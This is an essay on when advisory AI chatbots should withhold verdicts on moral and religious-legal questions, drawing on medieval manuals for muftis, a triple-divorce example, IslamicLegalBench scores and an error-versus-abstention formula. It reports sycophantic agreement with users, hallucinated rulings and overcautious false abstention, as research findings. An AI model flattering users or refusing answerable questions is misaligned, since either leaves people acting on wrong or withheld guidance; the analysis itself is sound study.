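# When advisory AI models should abstain on high-stakes moral and legal questions

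## Jurisconsults, advisory models and what abstention means

An advisory AI model is a chatbot that people consult about what they may, must or ought to do. It abstains when it withholds the verdict they asked for. In the tenth century, Muslim jurists who answered questions from the public began writing manuals on when to abstain. Roman and Jewish jurists held similar offices.

Suppose a Muslim wife types this into a chatbot: "My husband wrote 'you are divorced' three times in anger. Are we still married?" Classical Islamic law lets a husband end a marriage by declaring divorce (*talaq*). After a first or second declaration, he can take his wife back during a waiting period of roughly three menstrual cycles. After a third he cannot, and the couple can remarry only after she has married another man, consummated that marriage and the marriage has ended. The couple's future together therefore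 depends on whether his three angry messages count as three divorces, one or none.

A wrong answer from the model can do harm either way. If it leads her to believe wrongly that the marriage stands, the couple will go on living together in what they themselves would regard as sin. If it leads her to believe wrongly that the marriage is over, she may leave a man who is still her husband, and perhaps marry someone else. In *Resolving Family Issues*, Egypt's Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, warns that people may act immediately on an AI-generated reply that declares a divorce effective. But silence can harm her too. If the messages amounted to a single divorce, the waiting period is already running, and her husband may let it lapse if he doesn't know that he needs to take her back. She also has to decide where to sleep tonight. A polite refusal to discuss religious law helps with neither problem.

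Qualified people disagree about the answer. In April 2026 a husband texted his wife the word "talaq" three times and then said that he had not meant it. Most local scholars told her that the marriage was valid, while a few international websites held that three declarations at once end a marriage whatever the intention. She asked Islamweb, a site that publishes fatwas, the non-binding opinions of Islamic jurists. It answered in *Divorce Issued Through Written Messages and Voice Recordings* that written words of divorce take effect only if the husband intended a divorce, and then count as one divorce unless he specifically intended three. Darul Ifta Birmingham, a fatwa office in England that follows the Hanafi school, holds in *Divorce Over WhatsApp Text* that explicit wording a husband repeats three times, aloud or by text, generally amounts to three divorces.

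Scholars also disagree about whether a divorce declared in anger is valid. Qureshi, answering for the Birmingham office in *Clarification Regarding Multiple Divorce Statements Issued Via Text Message*, wrote that divorce takes effect in anger and even in jest, whereas Emirates 24/7 reported a scholar's ruling that a declaration in anger is not valid. The wife may also be asking about state law, which can differ from the religious rulings. In 2019, India's parliament made instant triple divorce void, including by electronic message.

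Many people now ask chatbots how to act. In a February 2026 survey for Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 20% of US adults said they use chatbots for medical advice, and 10% for emotional support or advice. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic classified about 639,000 conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, on topics including law, ethics and spirituality. That share probably understates the demand for verdicts, because the classifier excluded requests for objective information, and a question such as "are we still married?" looks like such a request.

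Two other findings from the same data are relevant to the wife's case. Some users told Claude that they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional, and for them "ask a professional" is close to no answer. Anthropic also found sycophantic replies, which agree too readily with the user, in 38% of the conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, against 9% overall. A wife who badly wants to hear that she is still married is asking about both topics. In the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, the rate on relationships was roughly half as high.

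### The jurisconsult's office

A jurisconsult is a legal expert who gives opinions on request. Unlike a judge's rulings, these opinions are generally not binding, though in Rome, where the term comes from, they sometimes could be. Under the Republic, a *iurisconsultus* was usually a man of standing whom private people, magistrates and judges consulted, and he needed no appointment. Augustus then gave selected jurists the *ius respondendi*, a licence to give opinions on the emperor's authority. Historians still disagree about exactly what the licence conferred, but the second-century jurist Gaius wrote that when the authorised jurists all agreed, their opinion had the force of law, and that when they disagreed, the judge could follow whichever opinion he liked.

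In Jewish law the corresponding figure is the decisor (*posek*), a rabbi who answers practical questions, often in writing. His authority rests on his learning and on other people's recognition of it, not on a ruler's licence. His answer also constrains the questioner, because under a Talmudic rule a person who has heard from one sage that something is forbidden should not ask a second sage for permission.

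In Islamic law, the jurisconsult is the mufti, and his opinion is a fatwa. Muslim jurists defined the office largely by contrast with that of the judge (*qadi*). Ibn al-Salah, a thirteenth-century jurist, compared the mufti to someone who passes on a report, because he tells the questioner what the law is and his fatwa, unlike a judge's verdict, is not binding. Yet *A Typology of Fatwas* (Skovgaard-Petersen, 2015) describes judges who consulted a mufti on a difficult point and litigants who obtained a fatwa to strengthen their case in court.

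A mufti also has less information than a judge, because he hears one side and cannot summon the other. In *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*, a thirteenth-century chapter that is the main English source for a mufti's duties, al-Nawawi instructs him to answer the question as written, even if he knows more about the affair. If he wants to address facts that are not on the paper, he must state them as a condition. A chatbot is in much the same position, since it has only what the user chose to put into the conversation. In the divorce case the missing fact is the husband's intention, which is why Islamweb advised that he, not his wife, should see a scholar.

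Chatbots differ from muftis in scale, though. Skovgaard-Petersen distinguishes the everyday private fatwa, which a mufti can fit to the person in front of him, from the public fatwa in print or on a website, in which the mufti avoids individual circumstances and tries to state something valid for everyone. A chatbot's reply is private in form, but one developer's training choices shape the replies that millions of people receive, so a bad habit of answering, or of not answering, affects far more people than one mufti's habits could.

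A mufti was not free to keep silent whenever he felt unsure. Al-Nawawi calls answering a communal duty, so if one qualified person answers, the others are excused. If nobody else in the locality is qualified, the duty falls on the mufti who was asked. There is no duty to answer a layperson's question about something that hasn't happened. The manuals for muftis are largely about how to reconcile the duty to answer with the risk of being wrong.

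### The manuals and their authors

Four writers of the Shafi'i school, one of the main traditions of Sunni law, produced the central line of manuals. The first was al-Saymari (died 996). *İbnü’s-Salâh’ın Fetva Usûlünün Bazı Temel Meselelerine Dair Değerlendirmeleri* (Çinar 2020), a Turkish study of Ibn al-Salah's method, identifies al-Saymari's manual as the earliest known independent work on the subject. The manual is lost, and scholars know its contents only from later quotations. Al-Saymari taught al-Mawardi (died 1058), whose large law book *al-Hawi* is another source for the later manuals.

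Al-Khatib al-Baghdadi (died 1071) was a historian and a specialist in hadith, the reports about Muhammad and his companions. He discussed the fatwa in a longer book on jurists and their training. Several rules are attributed to both him and al-Saymari, which suggests borrowing but doesn't prove it. He included reports with named chains of transmission. In one of them, Malik, the eighth-century founder of the Maliki school, says that he gave no fatwas until seventy people had testified that he was qualified. Al-Khatib also wanted the ruler to vet muftis and bar the unfit.

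Ibn al-Salah (died 1245) wrote the earliest surviving independent manual. Çinar shows that he drew on al-Saymari, al-Mawardi and al-Khatib. He sorted muftis into five grades by how far they can reason for themselves. Al-Nawawi (died 1277) then included his own chapter in the introduction to a large commentary on Shafi'i law. He writes that he studied the books of al-Saymari, al-Khatib and Ibn al-Salah, condensed them, and added material from other jurists of the school. In one of his own comments, which he marks with "I say", he forbids a mufti who merely transmits Shafi'i doctrine to rely on one or two books, because a position found in ten books can still differ from the school's preferred view.

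Ibn Hamdan (died 1295), who belonged to the rival Hanbali school, and al-Suyuti (died 1505) in turn copied Ibn al-Salah's list of a mufti's qualities unchanged. So when four manuals contain the same rule, it is often one opinion copied three times. The copying shows that jurists respected the rule, but not that it produced good advice.

### Normative questions, abstention and refusal

A normative question asks what is permitted, required or right. Whether the husband's three messages ended the marriage is a normative question, even though the wife phrases it as a request for information, while whether he sent them is a factual one. The stakes are high when acting on a wrong answer would do serious harm that the questioner or someone else could not easily undo. Ending a parent's treatment is the clearest example.

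Abstention means withholding the verdict. A model can abstain by staying silent, saying "I don't know", asking for facts ("did he intend a divorce?") or referring the questioner to a better-placed adviser. A hedge gives one or more views but weakens the commitment to any of them, as in "many scholars would say that you are still married, though opinions differ." A conditional answer is firmer because it gives a definite verdict for each version of the facts. Islamweb gave the wife a referral and a conditional answer in the same reply.

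Machine learning researchers often draw these distinctions differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of abstention in language models, defines abstention as refusing to answer, but treats it as a spectrum that also includes cautious answers with a disclaimer and lists of perspectives without a preference. For normative advice, it seems better to separate hedging from abstention. Al-Nawawi does so quite sharply, allowing a mufti who does not know the preferred view to hold back but denying that "there is a difference of opinion" is an answer.

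Refusing a harmful request differs from abstaining for lack of knowledge, although the two replies can be worded identically. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask whether more facts or more competence would lead the model to answer. A model that refuses to explain how to forge a divorce certificate may already have the information, and more would not change its reply. But if a model declines to tell the wife whether she is married, it might answer once it were given her husband's intention and the school the couple follow.

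Wen and colleagues keep the reasons for abstaining distinct within their framework. They give each exchange separate scores from 0 to 1 for whether anyone could answer the question, how confident the model is in its reply, and how well the question and reply accord with human values. A zero on any score means full abstention; otherwise, the designer decides how to combine them. But the final decision to withhold an answer merges these reasons, so a developer who looks only at how often a model declines cannot tell ignorance from caution about harm. Questions about divorce or dying are sensitive enough to trigger that caution even when the only relevant concern is whether the model knows the answer. The survey also counts requests for the model's personal opinions or values as grounds for abstaining, under the category of human values. Read broadly, that would exclude a large share of moral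 questions before anyone had checked whether the model could answer them well.

Engineers use the term selective prediction for deciding whether to answer or hold back. The model produces an answer, and a separate rule determines whether to release each one, typically by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. In one report that al-Nawawi passes on, Malik said "I don't know" to 32 of 48 questions. If he answered the other 16, his coverage was one third. His selective risk is unknown because the report does not include how many of the 16 he got right.

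A system that never answers makes no errors, so selective risk alone would favor silence. Silence does harm when it is a false abstention, meaning that the system withholds an answer that would have been correct and useful. Normative questions are also harder to score because someone has to judge the answers, and the muftis of Birmingham and those of Islamweb would judge the same reply about the three messages differently.

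### A code for persons and a specification for software

The comparison between muftis and models is an analogy, and a rule that served people may be useless in a specification for software, such as a model's abstention policy. Some rules in the manuals plainly do not carry over. Al-Nawawi tells the mufti not to answer when he is angry, hungry or drowsy, and discusses which ink he should use. A more serious gap is that the manuals rely on the mufti's fear for himself. Malik advised anyone about to answer to first place himself before Paradise and the Fire and consider how he would end up.

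Present-day muftis press this point. ‘Ayyad welcomes AI's help in finding sources and preparing a question for a scholar, but objects that AI does not bear a mufti's responsibility. Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta, the state fatwa office he heads, goes further. In *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*, it rules that relying on AI for a fatwa is impermissible, citing al-Nawawi and Ibn al-Salah on what a mufti must be. This is an objection to giving a model the mufti's authority, and it leaves open whether a model that people consult anyway would do less harm if it followed some of the mufti's rules.

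Developers now write codes of conduct in ordinary prose and train models to follow them, which narrows the gap between jurisconsults and advisory models. To improve its models' advice on relationships, Anthropic had Claude write two replies to each invented scenario, and a separate instance of Claude then graded how well they followed the company's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. A rule to answer only the facts on the paper could go into such a document with little rewording. Developers can also test a rule in a way that was impossible with Malik, by putting the same ten thousand questions to a model trained with the rule and one trained without it. They can then count the wrong answers and unnecessary abstentions to decide whether to keep the rule.

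## Which questions an adviser is competent to answer

Al-Nawawi sets out in advance which questions a mufti may answer. He sorts muftis by training, then restricts them further by field, language and subject. A developer could do the same for a model. It makes sense to set these limits in advance because an adviser who doesn't know enough to answer a question often doesn't realize it.

### Five classes of mufti

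At the top of the scheme in *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā* is the independent mufti, who works directly from the sources of the law and follows no school. Al-Nawawi thought that there had been none for a long time. The muftis whom people could actually consult belonged to a school, and they make up the other four classes. (He mostly numbers the classes, so the names below are descriptive.)

| Class | What he can do | Where he must stop |
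|---|---|---|
| Independent mufti | Derives rulings from the Quran, the reports about Muhammad, consensus and analogy | No school limits him |
| Independent within a school | Reasons for himself, using the method of the school's founder | He need not adopt the founder's conclusions |
| Extender | Derives new rulings from the founder's texts and principles | He may not go beyond those principles |
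| Weigher | Knows the school's positions and proofs, defends them and chooses between them | He has less skill than the extender in deriving new rulings |
| Transmitter | Knows and understands the school's positions, but is weak on proofs and analogies | He reports what the books hold and extends it only to plainly equivalent cases |

Every class of mufti must know the actual rulings and have an ingrained aptitude for law. A mufti need not memorise every ruling, as long as he knows most of them and can easily look up the rest. Al-Juwayni, an eleventh-century jurist whom al-Nawawi cites, held that a master of legal theory who had not memorised much of any school's law could not give fatwas from theory alone.

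The transmitter may report what he finds in his school's writings. When they don't cover a case, he may still answer if he can see "without a great deal of thought" that it is no different from one they do cover, or if an established rule of the school plainly applies. Otherwise he must abstain. Al-Juwayni expected this to be rare because the school's books covered so much.

Someone who has learned only a book or two falls below all five classes. A layperson may consult him only when no qualified mufti is within reach, at home or elsewhere. He may then pass on a ruling as it is written if he finds exactly the same case in a reliable book. He may not reason by analogy, even if he is convinced that two cases do not differ, because he could be mistaken.

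The difference matters for the wife whose husband wrote "you are divorced" three times. Suppose her adviser has a classical manual that covers divorce by letter. A transmitter might apply its ruling to a text message if he sees no relevant difference. The man with one or two books could tell her only the manual's ruling on letters. His caution looks reasonable here, since a husband who has to write and send a letter has time to calm down, and a husband with a phone may not.

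A transmitter must also attribute what he reports. Several jurists held that a man who merely follows a school may not give fatwas on its positions, while al-Qaffal allowed it. Ibn al-Salah read the ban as applying to someone who presents the ruling as his own. The proper form is "the school of al-Shafi'i is such-and-such". If the mufti has only an unreliable copy of a book and lacks the skill to judge whether the passage fits the school, he may say that he found it in a copy of so-and-so's book, but he may not present it as a fatwa.

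### Limits of field, language and subject

Competence in one field can be enough for a licence in that field. Al-Ghazali, an eleventh-century jurist and theologian, held that a person who has mastered inheritance law or the rites of pilgrimage may give fatwas on that subject alone, and al-Nawawi agreed. Some jurists rejected partial licences, and Ibn al-Sabbagh accepted them only for inheritance, perhaps because so much of it consists of fixed shares and arithmetic.

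Language is a separate limit. A mufti may not rule on oaths, acknowledgements of other people's rights or similar matters of wording unless he comes from the speaker's locality or knows its expressions as well as the locals do, because a phrase that binds the speaker in one town may not bind him in the next. Declarations of divorce seem to fall under the same rule. A model has been trained on more dialects than any mufti has heard, although mostly in writing. But when a user describes in English a quarrel that took place in Punjabi, the model doesn't have the original words, and the answer depends on them.

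The rule about speculative theology is meant more to protect the questioner from harmful debate than to guard against the mufti's ignorance. Ibn al-Salah tells the mufti not to give detailed answers to questions such as whether God's speech consists of letters and sounds, and to steer laypeople back to a general statement of faith. Al-Ghazali compared those who draw laypeople into such debates to someone who invites children who can't swim well into the deepest part of the sea. Ibn al-Salah allows a short, clear answer when the questioner sincerely wants guidance and does not come from people who like to dispute. A developer who copied this rule should record it as a protection for users rather than as a gap in the model's knowledge.

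A mufti cannot settle for himself whether he is qualified. Malik waited for seventy people to vouch for him, and said that nobody should consider himself fit for anything until he has asked those who know more. Al-Khatib wanted the ruler to ask the scholars of the day about each mufti. The questioner also had to check, and could not assume that a man was competent because he held a teaching post. Al-Nawawi let the questioner rely on a mufti's public reputation, but a later jurist objected that a reputation among laypeople might rest on fraud. Ibn al-Salah wanted anyone who vouched for a mufti to know enough to tell a sound mufti from a doubtful one, because laypeople are often deceived.

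By Ibn al-Salah's standard, a chatbot's popularity is very weak evidence that it gives good religious advice. A test that specialists write and mark comes closer to what he had in mind.

### Whether a language model is a transmitter

Of the five classes, the transmitter looks the most like a language model. A model has no legal authority of its own, and a user who follows what it reports would be following the school. Training it to write "the Hanafi school holds" is easy. The exception for someone with only a book or two also seems to fit, since some users turn to chatbots because they can't reach anyone better.

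Some official services already stay within these limits. *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models* (Ahmad 2026) describes Dubai's Virtual Ifta, which answered a fixed set of common questions, and the UAE Fatwa Council's chatbot, which draws on a fixed body of approved material. Such a system avoids bad analogies by drawing none, but it is useless for questions nobody foresaw. CSIS's *Chat GPMufti* reports that the UAE government ended Virtual Ifta within two years as it turned to business uses of AI, though Ahmad reports that the Dubai authorities and the Council have since expanded their chatbot services.

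A general-purpose model, by contrast, composes each answer from patterns it learned across a huge amount of text, unless it has a document to consult. When it writes "the Hanafi school holds", it may not be drawing on any particular book. Ahmad points out that these answers lack the chain of transmission on which Islamic scholarship rests. He also warns that chatbots tend to merge the positions of several schools into one answer. A reader then can't tell a settled position from a disputed or invented one. A model will also readily extend a ruling to a new case that the books don't cover, and its wording may not show whether it is reporting a ruling or extending one.

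A more basic objection is that a transmitter's essential skill is exact recall, and the best available evidence suggests that models have been weakest at it.

### IslamicLegalBench

*IslamicLegalBench* (Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 718 questions. An expert in Islamic law read 38 texts from seven Sunni and Shi'i schools, spanning 1,200 years, and extracted 271 questions with answers. The team turned these into 13 tasks at three levels of difficulty. The easiest tasks asked mainly for facts about a book, such as its author or whether it discusses a given concept. The middle level asked for exact content, such as the conditions of a valid contract. The hardest asked for the reason behind a rule, its application to new facts, or a comparison between schools.

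The models answered from memory, without search, and the team favoured texts that circulate little online. Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked the answers against reference answers. Two experts independently marked 140 of the answers to the middle and hard questions, and their marks largely agreed with o3's. The figures below are for prompts that included worked examples.

| Model | Correct (%) | Hallucinated (%) | False premises accepted (%) | Abstained (%) |
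|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.65 | 21.25 | 17.65 | 0.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.63 | 19.18 | 7.84 | 3.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.79 | 27.53 | 7.84 | 0.46 |
| Grok-4 | 61.69 | 27.61 | 25.49 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 54.21 | 33.75 | 60.78 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3 235B | 48.87 | 38.10 | 47.06 | 0.00 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46.78 | 31.72 | 41.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.72 | 59.21 | 86.27 | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.96 | 57.44 | 72.55 | 0.75 |

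Under the paper's rubric, a hallucination is any wrong answer, or a partly right one with invented content. The overall scores are plain averages over the 13 tasks, so a task with five questions comparing schools counts as much as one with 267 questions about whether a book discusses a concept. If every question counted equally, GPT-5 would score about 77%. Neither score measures how often an ordinary user would get a wrong ruling, because few people ask a chatbot whether an eleventh-century manual covers a particular concept.

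The abstention rates are the most worrying result for an adviser. Every model, strong or weak, answered more than 96% of the time, by the same kind of average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained most, mainly when asked which other jurists an author mentions. GPT-5 almost never abstained, though it was wrong or only partly right on about a third of the benchmark. So these models would not have limited themselves to a sensible range of questions without being told to.

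Elmahjub and colleagues also asked the models 51 questions that each contained a false assumption. One, for example, treated a well-known Hanafi work as a major book of the Maliki school. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the false assumption in 44 of the questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted it in four. Giving the models worked examples raised the average acceptance rate from 37% to 41%. All but six of the false assumptions concerned a book's school, author or date, so the results are only indirect evidence of what a model does when a user misstates the law of divorce.

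### Why exact conditions were harder than broad reasoning

GPT-5 averaged 76% on the easy tasks, 54% on the middle ones and 65% on the hard ones. Some of the hard tasks contain very few questions, but a more direct comparison shows the same pattern. All nine models did better at explaining the reason for a rule (63 questions) than at listing exact conditions (34 questions). GPT-5 scored 78% on the first and 47% on the second.

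One case involves *salam*, a sale in which the buyer pays now for goods that the seller delivers later. The team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which conditions Abu Hanifa, founder of the Hanafi school, set for this contract according to an eleventh-century manual. The reference answer lists six: the type, variety, description and quantity of the goods, the delivery date and the amount of the price. The model added that the goods must be available and that the parties must specify the place of delivery. It correctly answered another question, about the manual's reasons for forbidding the sale of one debt for another.

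Hanafi jurists require both of the added conditions in at least some sales of this kind, so the model had arguably stated real Hanafi law but attached it to the wrong list. That would be a small mistake for an independent jurist, but it is a serious one for a transmitter, because people have reason to listen to him only if the text contains what he reports.

Elmahjub and colleagues attribute the gap to how models store what they learn. Many texts discuss why Islamic law restricts uncertainty in contracts, and a model can build a good answer from what they generally say. A particular jurist's list of conditions has only one correct version, and a model that hasn't retained it fills the gaps with plausible guesses. The marking probably contributes too, because an answer earns full marks only if it contains every core element. An answer that must list six conditions falls short if it misses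 any of them, while an answer about reasons may need only one or two points.

Either way, the models look less like transmitters than like al-Juwayni's legal theorist, who argues well but hasn't learned the rulings. This is awkward in an adviser, because laypeople will naturally take good argument as a sign of knowledge.

It may also be one of the easier problems to fix. Al-Nawawi allows a mufti to look things up, and a developer can give a model the books. Elmahjub and colleagues didn't test this, but they cite earlier work in which American legal research tools that search a database before answering still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. *When algorithms pretend to issue fatwas* (Alghifari, Artalim Zaim and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI platforms on the rules of dry ablution in the four main Sunni schools. All six made errors, including those built for Islamic content, but the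 researchers concluded from the specialised systems that accuracy is technically achievable with curated sources.

IslamicLegalBench tested models that were available between mid and late 2025, the oldest of which, Llama 3.1, came out in July 2024. Current models are considerably stronger in general, so these scores shouldn't be used to estimate how often current models err. The difference between tasks seems more likely to last than the scores, at least for models that answer from memory.

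If it does last, a scope defined only by topic is too coarse. A rule that lets a model answer questions about contracts would cover both the *salam* list, which it got wrong, and the question about debts, which it got right. It would make more sense to let the model explain the reasons for a rule freely but state exact conditions only from a text it has been given. Some topics may still warrant a general licence. Elmahjub and colleagues note that models have reached high accuracy on inheritance questions, the one field in which Ibn al-Sabbagh was willing to license a specialist.

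### What religious authorities have ruled

Religious authorities have mostly rejected the AI mufti, but they differ on what they forbid. Scholars from Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama, a very large traditionalist Muslim organisation, met in September 2023, according to *AI dan pentingnya generasi digital non radikalis*, from the Indonesian news agency ANTARA. They allowed Muslims to put religious questions to AI but forbade them to act on the answers as guidance. Hasan Nuri Hidayatullah, who chaired the commission, told reporters that AI might surpass human intelligence but that nobody could yet guarantee the truth of its answers. ANTARA reported that he also thought systems built by non-Muslims were biased. The organisation's remedy was to build its own AI, with content from people who have the authority to give fatwas.

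The ruling by Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta against relying on AI for fatwas is also based largely on how well the applications perform. Its jurists object that the answers may be right, wrong or contrary to established rulings, that no sound method produces them, and that the applications can't assess the information they use. They also cite al-Qarafi, a thirteenth-century Maliki jurist, who held that a ruling based on custom must change when the custom does. They conclude that no *current* application matches a qualified human, which leaves open how they would judge a better one. Aaj TV's *Egypt’s Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible* (January 2026) reported a similar ruling on using AI to interpret the Quran.

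Yet the same institution wants AI tools of its own. In August 2025 it hosted delegations from more than 80 countries at a conference on muftis and AI. The closing statement, which Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta published in *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* (2025), urges the public not to seek answers from unreviewed AI applications, but also calls for new AI tools "to serve moderate fatwa".

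Jordan's Iftaa' Department has published a firmer view, in a researcher's article rather than a formal ruling. *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas* (Al-Sharif, 2026) says a mufti may use AI, under his supervision, to gather opinions, index evidence and search past fatwas. It also says that he may not delegate the fatwa itself and that nobody may attribute a fatwa to a machine.

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes AI permissible by default under six conditions, including a lawful purpose and transparency in use, and recommends studying whether AI should have legal personality. It doesn't mention fatwas or require qualified scholars to vet AI output on religious matters, although Elmahjub and colleagues cite the Academy for the view that scholars must do so.

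### Accuracy, piety and responsibility

Better models could meet some of these objections but not others. Nahdlatul Ulama objects mainly on grounds of accuracy, so a model that proved more reliable than the muftis people actually consult would largely answer that objection. Al-Sharif's list of a mufti's qualifications includes knowledge of the texts, local custom and the rules for preferring one opinion to another. A model could in principle learn these, and specialists could test whether it had. But the list also includes being a Muslim with legal capacity and fearing God, and a model could not meet those requirements however good its answers became.

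Understanding the questioner's circumstances seems to be mostly a matter of skill. ‘Ayyad objects that a machine may respond only to the words in a prompt, while a scholar has to understand the person asking. That is a fair criticism of many chatbots. But the mufti al-Nawawi describes often had only a written question, and a model can ask for details that the question leaves out.

Piety is more complicated because in the manuals it also serves a practical purpose. Ibn al-Salah wanted a mufti whom kinship, enmity or personal advantage would not sway. Developers can measure whether a model slants its answers, as Anthropic did when it counted replies that agreed too readily with the user, but passing such a test would not satisfy the religious condition. Al-Nawawi accepts fatwas from a man of outwardly good character whose inner character nobody has examined, because inner character is hard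 to know. That concession is for a believer whose piety is unproven, however, and it is difficult to see how it could extend to software.

A model can't answer to God for its rulings, but people could be held responsible for them. Ahmad worries that responsibility is spread across developers, institutions and those who curate the data, leaving users with nowhere to appeal. In *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence*, AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues (2026) would hold developers to the standard that Islamic law applied to physicians, who were answerable before God and also liable for foreseeable harm. This would give the wife someone to hold responsible for a bad answer, but that person would not be a mufti.

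The classical jurist al-Nawawi reports Abu Ishaq al-Isfarayini's view that a qualified mufti must pay for damage when his fatwa contradicts decisive evidence, but that an unqualified one owes nothing, because the questioner was at fault for asking him. Al-Nawawi found this view obscure and suggested other ways to settle the matter. If a court applied al-Isfarayini's view to chatbots, a developer could escape liability by arguing that its model was never competent to answer.

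## Weighing a wrong answer against a withheld one

An adviser who may be wrong can do harm by answering or by keeping quiet. Muslim and Jewish jurists left sayings about both dangers. Engineers compare the two harms with a short formula that leads to many of the same conclusions the jurists reached.

### The jurists' case for silence

Near the start of *The Etiquettes of a Fatwā*, al-Nawawi collects sayings in praise of not answering. Two companions of Muhammad, Ibn Mas'ud and Ibn 'Abbas, said that anyone who gives a fatwa on everything people ask him is mad. When someone once asked al-Shafi'i why he had not answered a question, he said he was waiting to know whether silence or an answer was better. Malik said "I don't know" to 32 of 48 questions, and on another occasion he may have answered none of about fifty. When someone told him that a question he had declined was light, he grew angry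 and said that nothing in knowledge is light.

Fear of God explains much of this. A mufti tells people what God requires of them, so he expects to answer for his mistakes in the next life. The early scholar Ibn al-Munkadir said that a scholar steps between God and His creation and should take care how he does so.

The sayings also contain a more worldly argument, that eagerness to answer is a sign of ignorance. According to one, the people boldest in giving fatwas know the least. Al-Shafi'i said he had never seen anyone better equipped to give fatwas, or more reluctant to give them, than his contemporary Ibn 'Uyayna. Khan, in *A Motto From Our Masters*, a modern article for students of Islamic law, reports al-Nawawi's view that saying "I don't know" doesn't lower a scholar's standing but shows that he is learned, because an ignorant man doesn't know what he is missing. This view removes one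 reason to bluff, but it also gives a scholar who wants to look learned a reason to say "I don't know" too often.

### The duty to answer

Abu Hanifa said that he would have given no fatwas if he had not feared before God that knowledge would be lost. He added that the people who asked got the delight and he got the burden. A mufti who thought only of his own soul would hardly ever answer, because he would have to account for a wrong answer, while the questioner is mostly the one who suffers if he stays silent.

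The communal duty to answer works against that incentive, because a mufti with no qualified colleague nearby can't leave the question to others. Jurists disagreed about whether a mufti must answer if there is a qualified colleague in town who isn't present when the question is asked. Al-Nawawi thought it more correct that he need not, and cited a report of early Muslims who passed a question from one to the next. Al-Nawawi also held that a mufti may normally take a stipend from the public treasury, but not when the duty to answer is his alone.

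In *Sotah 22*, a passage of the Babylonian Talmud, the third-century rabbi Rab uses one verse to condemn both unqualified students who decide questions of law and qualified students who don't. The verse, Proverbs 7:26, says of a dangerous woman that "she hath cast down many wounded, yea, all her slain are a mighty host." Rab applies the first half to the unqualified students and the second half to the qualified ones. The passage also condemns people who decide cases from legal teachings they have memorised, and quotes a popular saying that such a reciter "knows not what he says". This resembles the worry that a language model repeats law without understanding it.

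In his twelfth-century code of Jewish law (Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Torah Study*), Maimonides calls an unqualified student who issues rulings foolish, wicked and arrogant. He also criticizes a qualified sage who refrains from ruling, writing that he holds back the Torah and puts stumbling blocks before the blind. An annotator on Sefaria points out that Maimonides limits this second criticism elsewhere in the code. He blames the silent sage only when "the generation needs him", and praises a sage who holds back because he knows that another fit person is available.

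The annotator also tells of a student who refused a post as a community's rabbi because he was afraid of ruling for so many people. His teacher asked whether he should send someone who was not afraid. If careful people refuse to answer, the questions will go to careless ones. The *Kessef Mishneh*, a commentary on Maimonides' code, contains a similar argument: there are now so many unworthy students that no worthy one should hesitate to rule.

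### How far muftis followed the sayings

The sayings are not reliable statistics. Al-Nawawi writes that he quotes them to seek their blessings. In Khan's version of the story about Malik, a delegation had brought the 48 questions to Medina from far away, and the questions were difficult. A student protested that Malik could hardly send such people home without an answer, and Malik replied, "Tell them Malik does not know." If people saved their hardest questions for the most famous jurist in the city, Malik might have declined two thirds of those and still answered nearly all the ordinary ones.

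Ebussuud, the chief mufti of the Ottoman Empire from 1545 to 1574, looks like a counterexample to the sayings. In *Change Visible from a Distance*, Ergene and Kaygun analysed 5,012 of his fatwas by computer, about 170 for each year he held office. He probably issued many more, since the compilers of fatwa collections seem to have left some out, perhaps because they were repetitive.

Ebussuud could work at that pace because he had a staff. Scribes with legal training rewrote each question in a standard form, and legal scholars sometimes drafted an answer before he saw the question. He wrote the scribes a guide to phrasing questions so that he could answer them exactly and in very few words. Because his staff turned many questions into ones he could answer safely, he was not simply taking more risks than Malik.

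The collections can't show how often he declined, because they preserve the questions he answered. They do show that much of a chief mufti's work dealt with familiar subjects. Ergene and Kaygun found that most fatwas by three later chief muftis were about a few topics, including women, family problems, contracts and lawsuits. Al-Nawawi allows a mufti to reply at once when he already knows the answer from an earlier case, and he explains early scholars' quick replies the same way.

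Malik and Ebussuud may therefore have applied much the same standard to different questions, so it makes little sense to copy Malik's rate of abstention into a model, or to set any fixed quota of "I don't know". Developers need a rule for deciding whether a model should abstain on each individual question.

### A rule for the single question

Let E be the harm that a wrong answer does and A the harm that withholding an answer does, both on the same scale. Assume that a right answer does no harm. If p is the chance that the answer is right, then answering does an average harm of (1 − p) × E, and withholding does a harm of A. It is better to answer when

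(1 − p) × E < A, which is the same as p > 1 − A/E.

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025), a survey of systems that can abstain, traces this approach to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. In the survey's version, the designer sets a penalty for abstaining, and the system learns when to answer so as to minimize the total penalty from errors and abstentions.

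Suppose a wrong answer does a harm of 10 (E) and withholding an answer does a harm of 1 (A). The model should then answer only if its chance of being right is above 0.9. At a chance of 0.7, answering would do an average harm of 3, compared with 1 for withholding. If the questioner can reach no other adviser and A rises to 5, the threshold falls to 0.5. The model should then answer even though its chance of being right is still 0.7, because the average harm of 3 from answering is now less than the harm of 5 from withholding.

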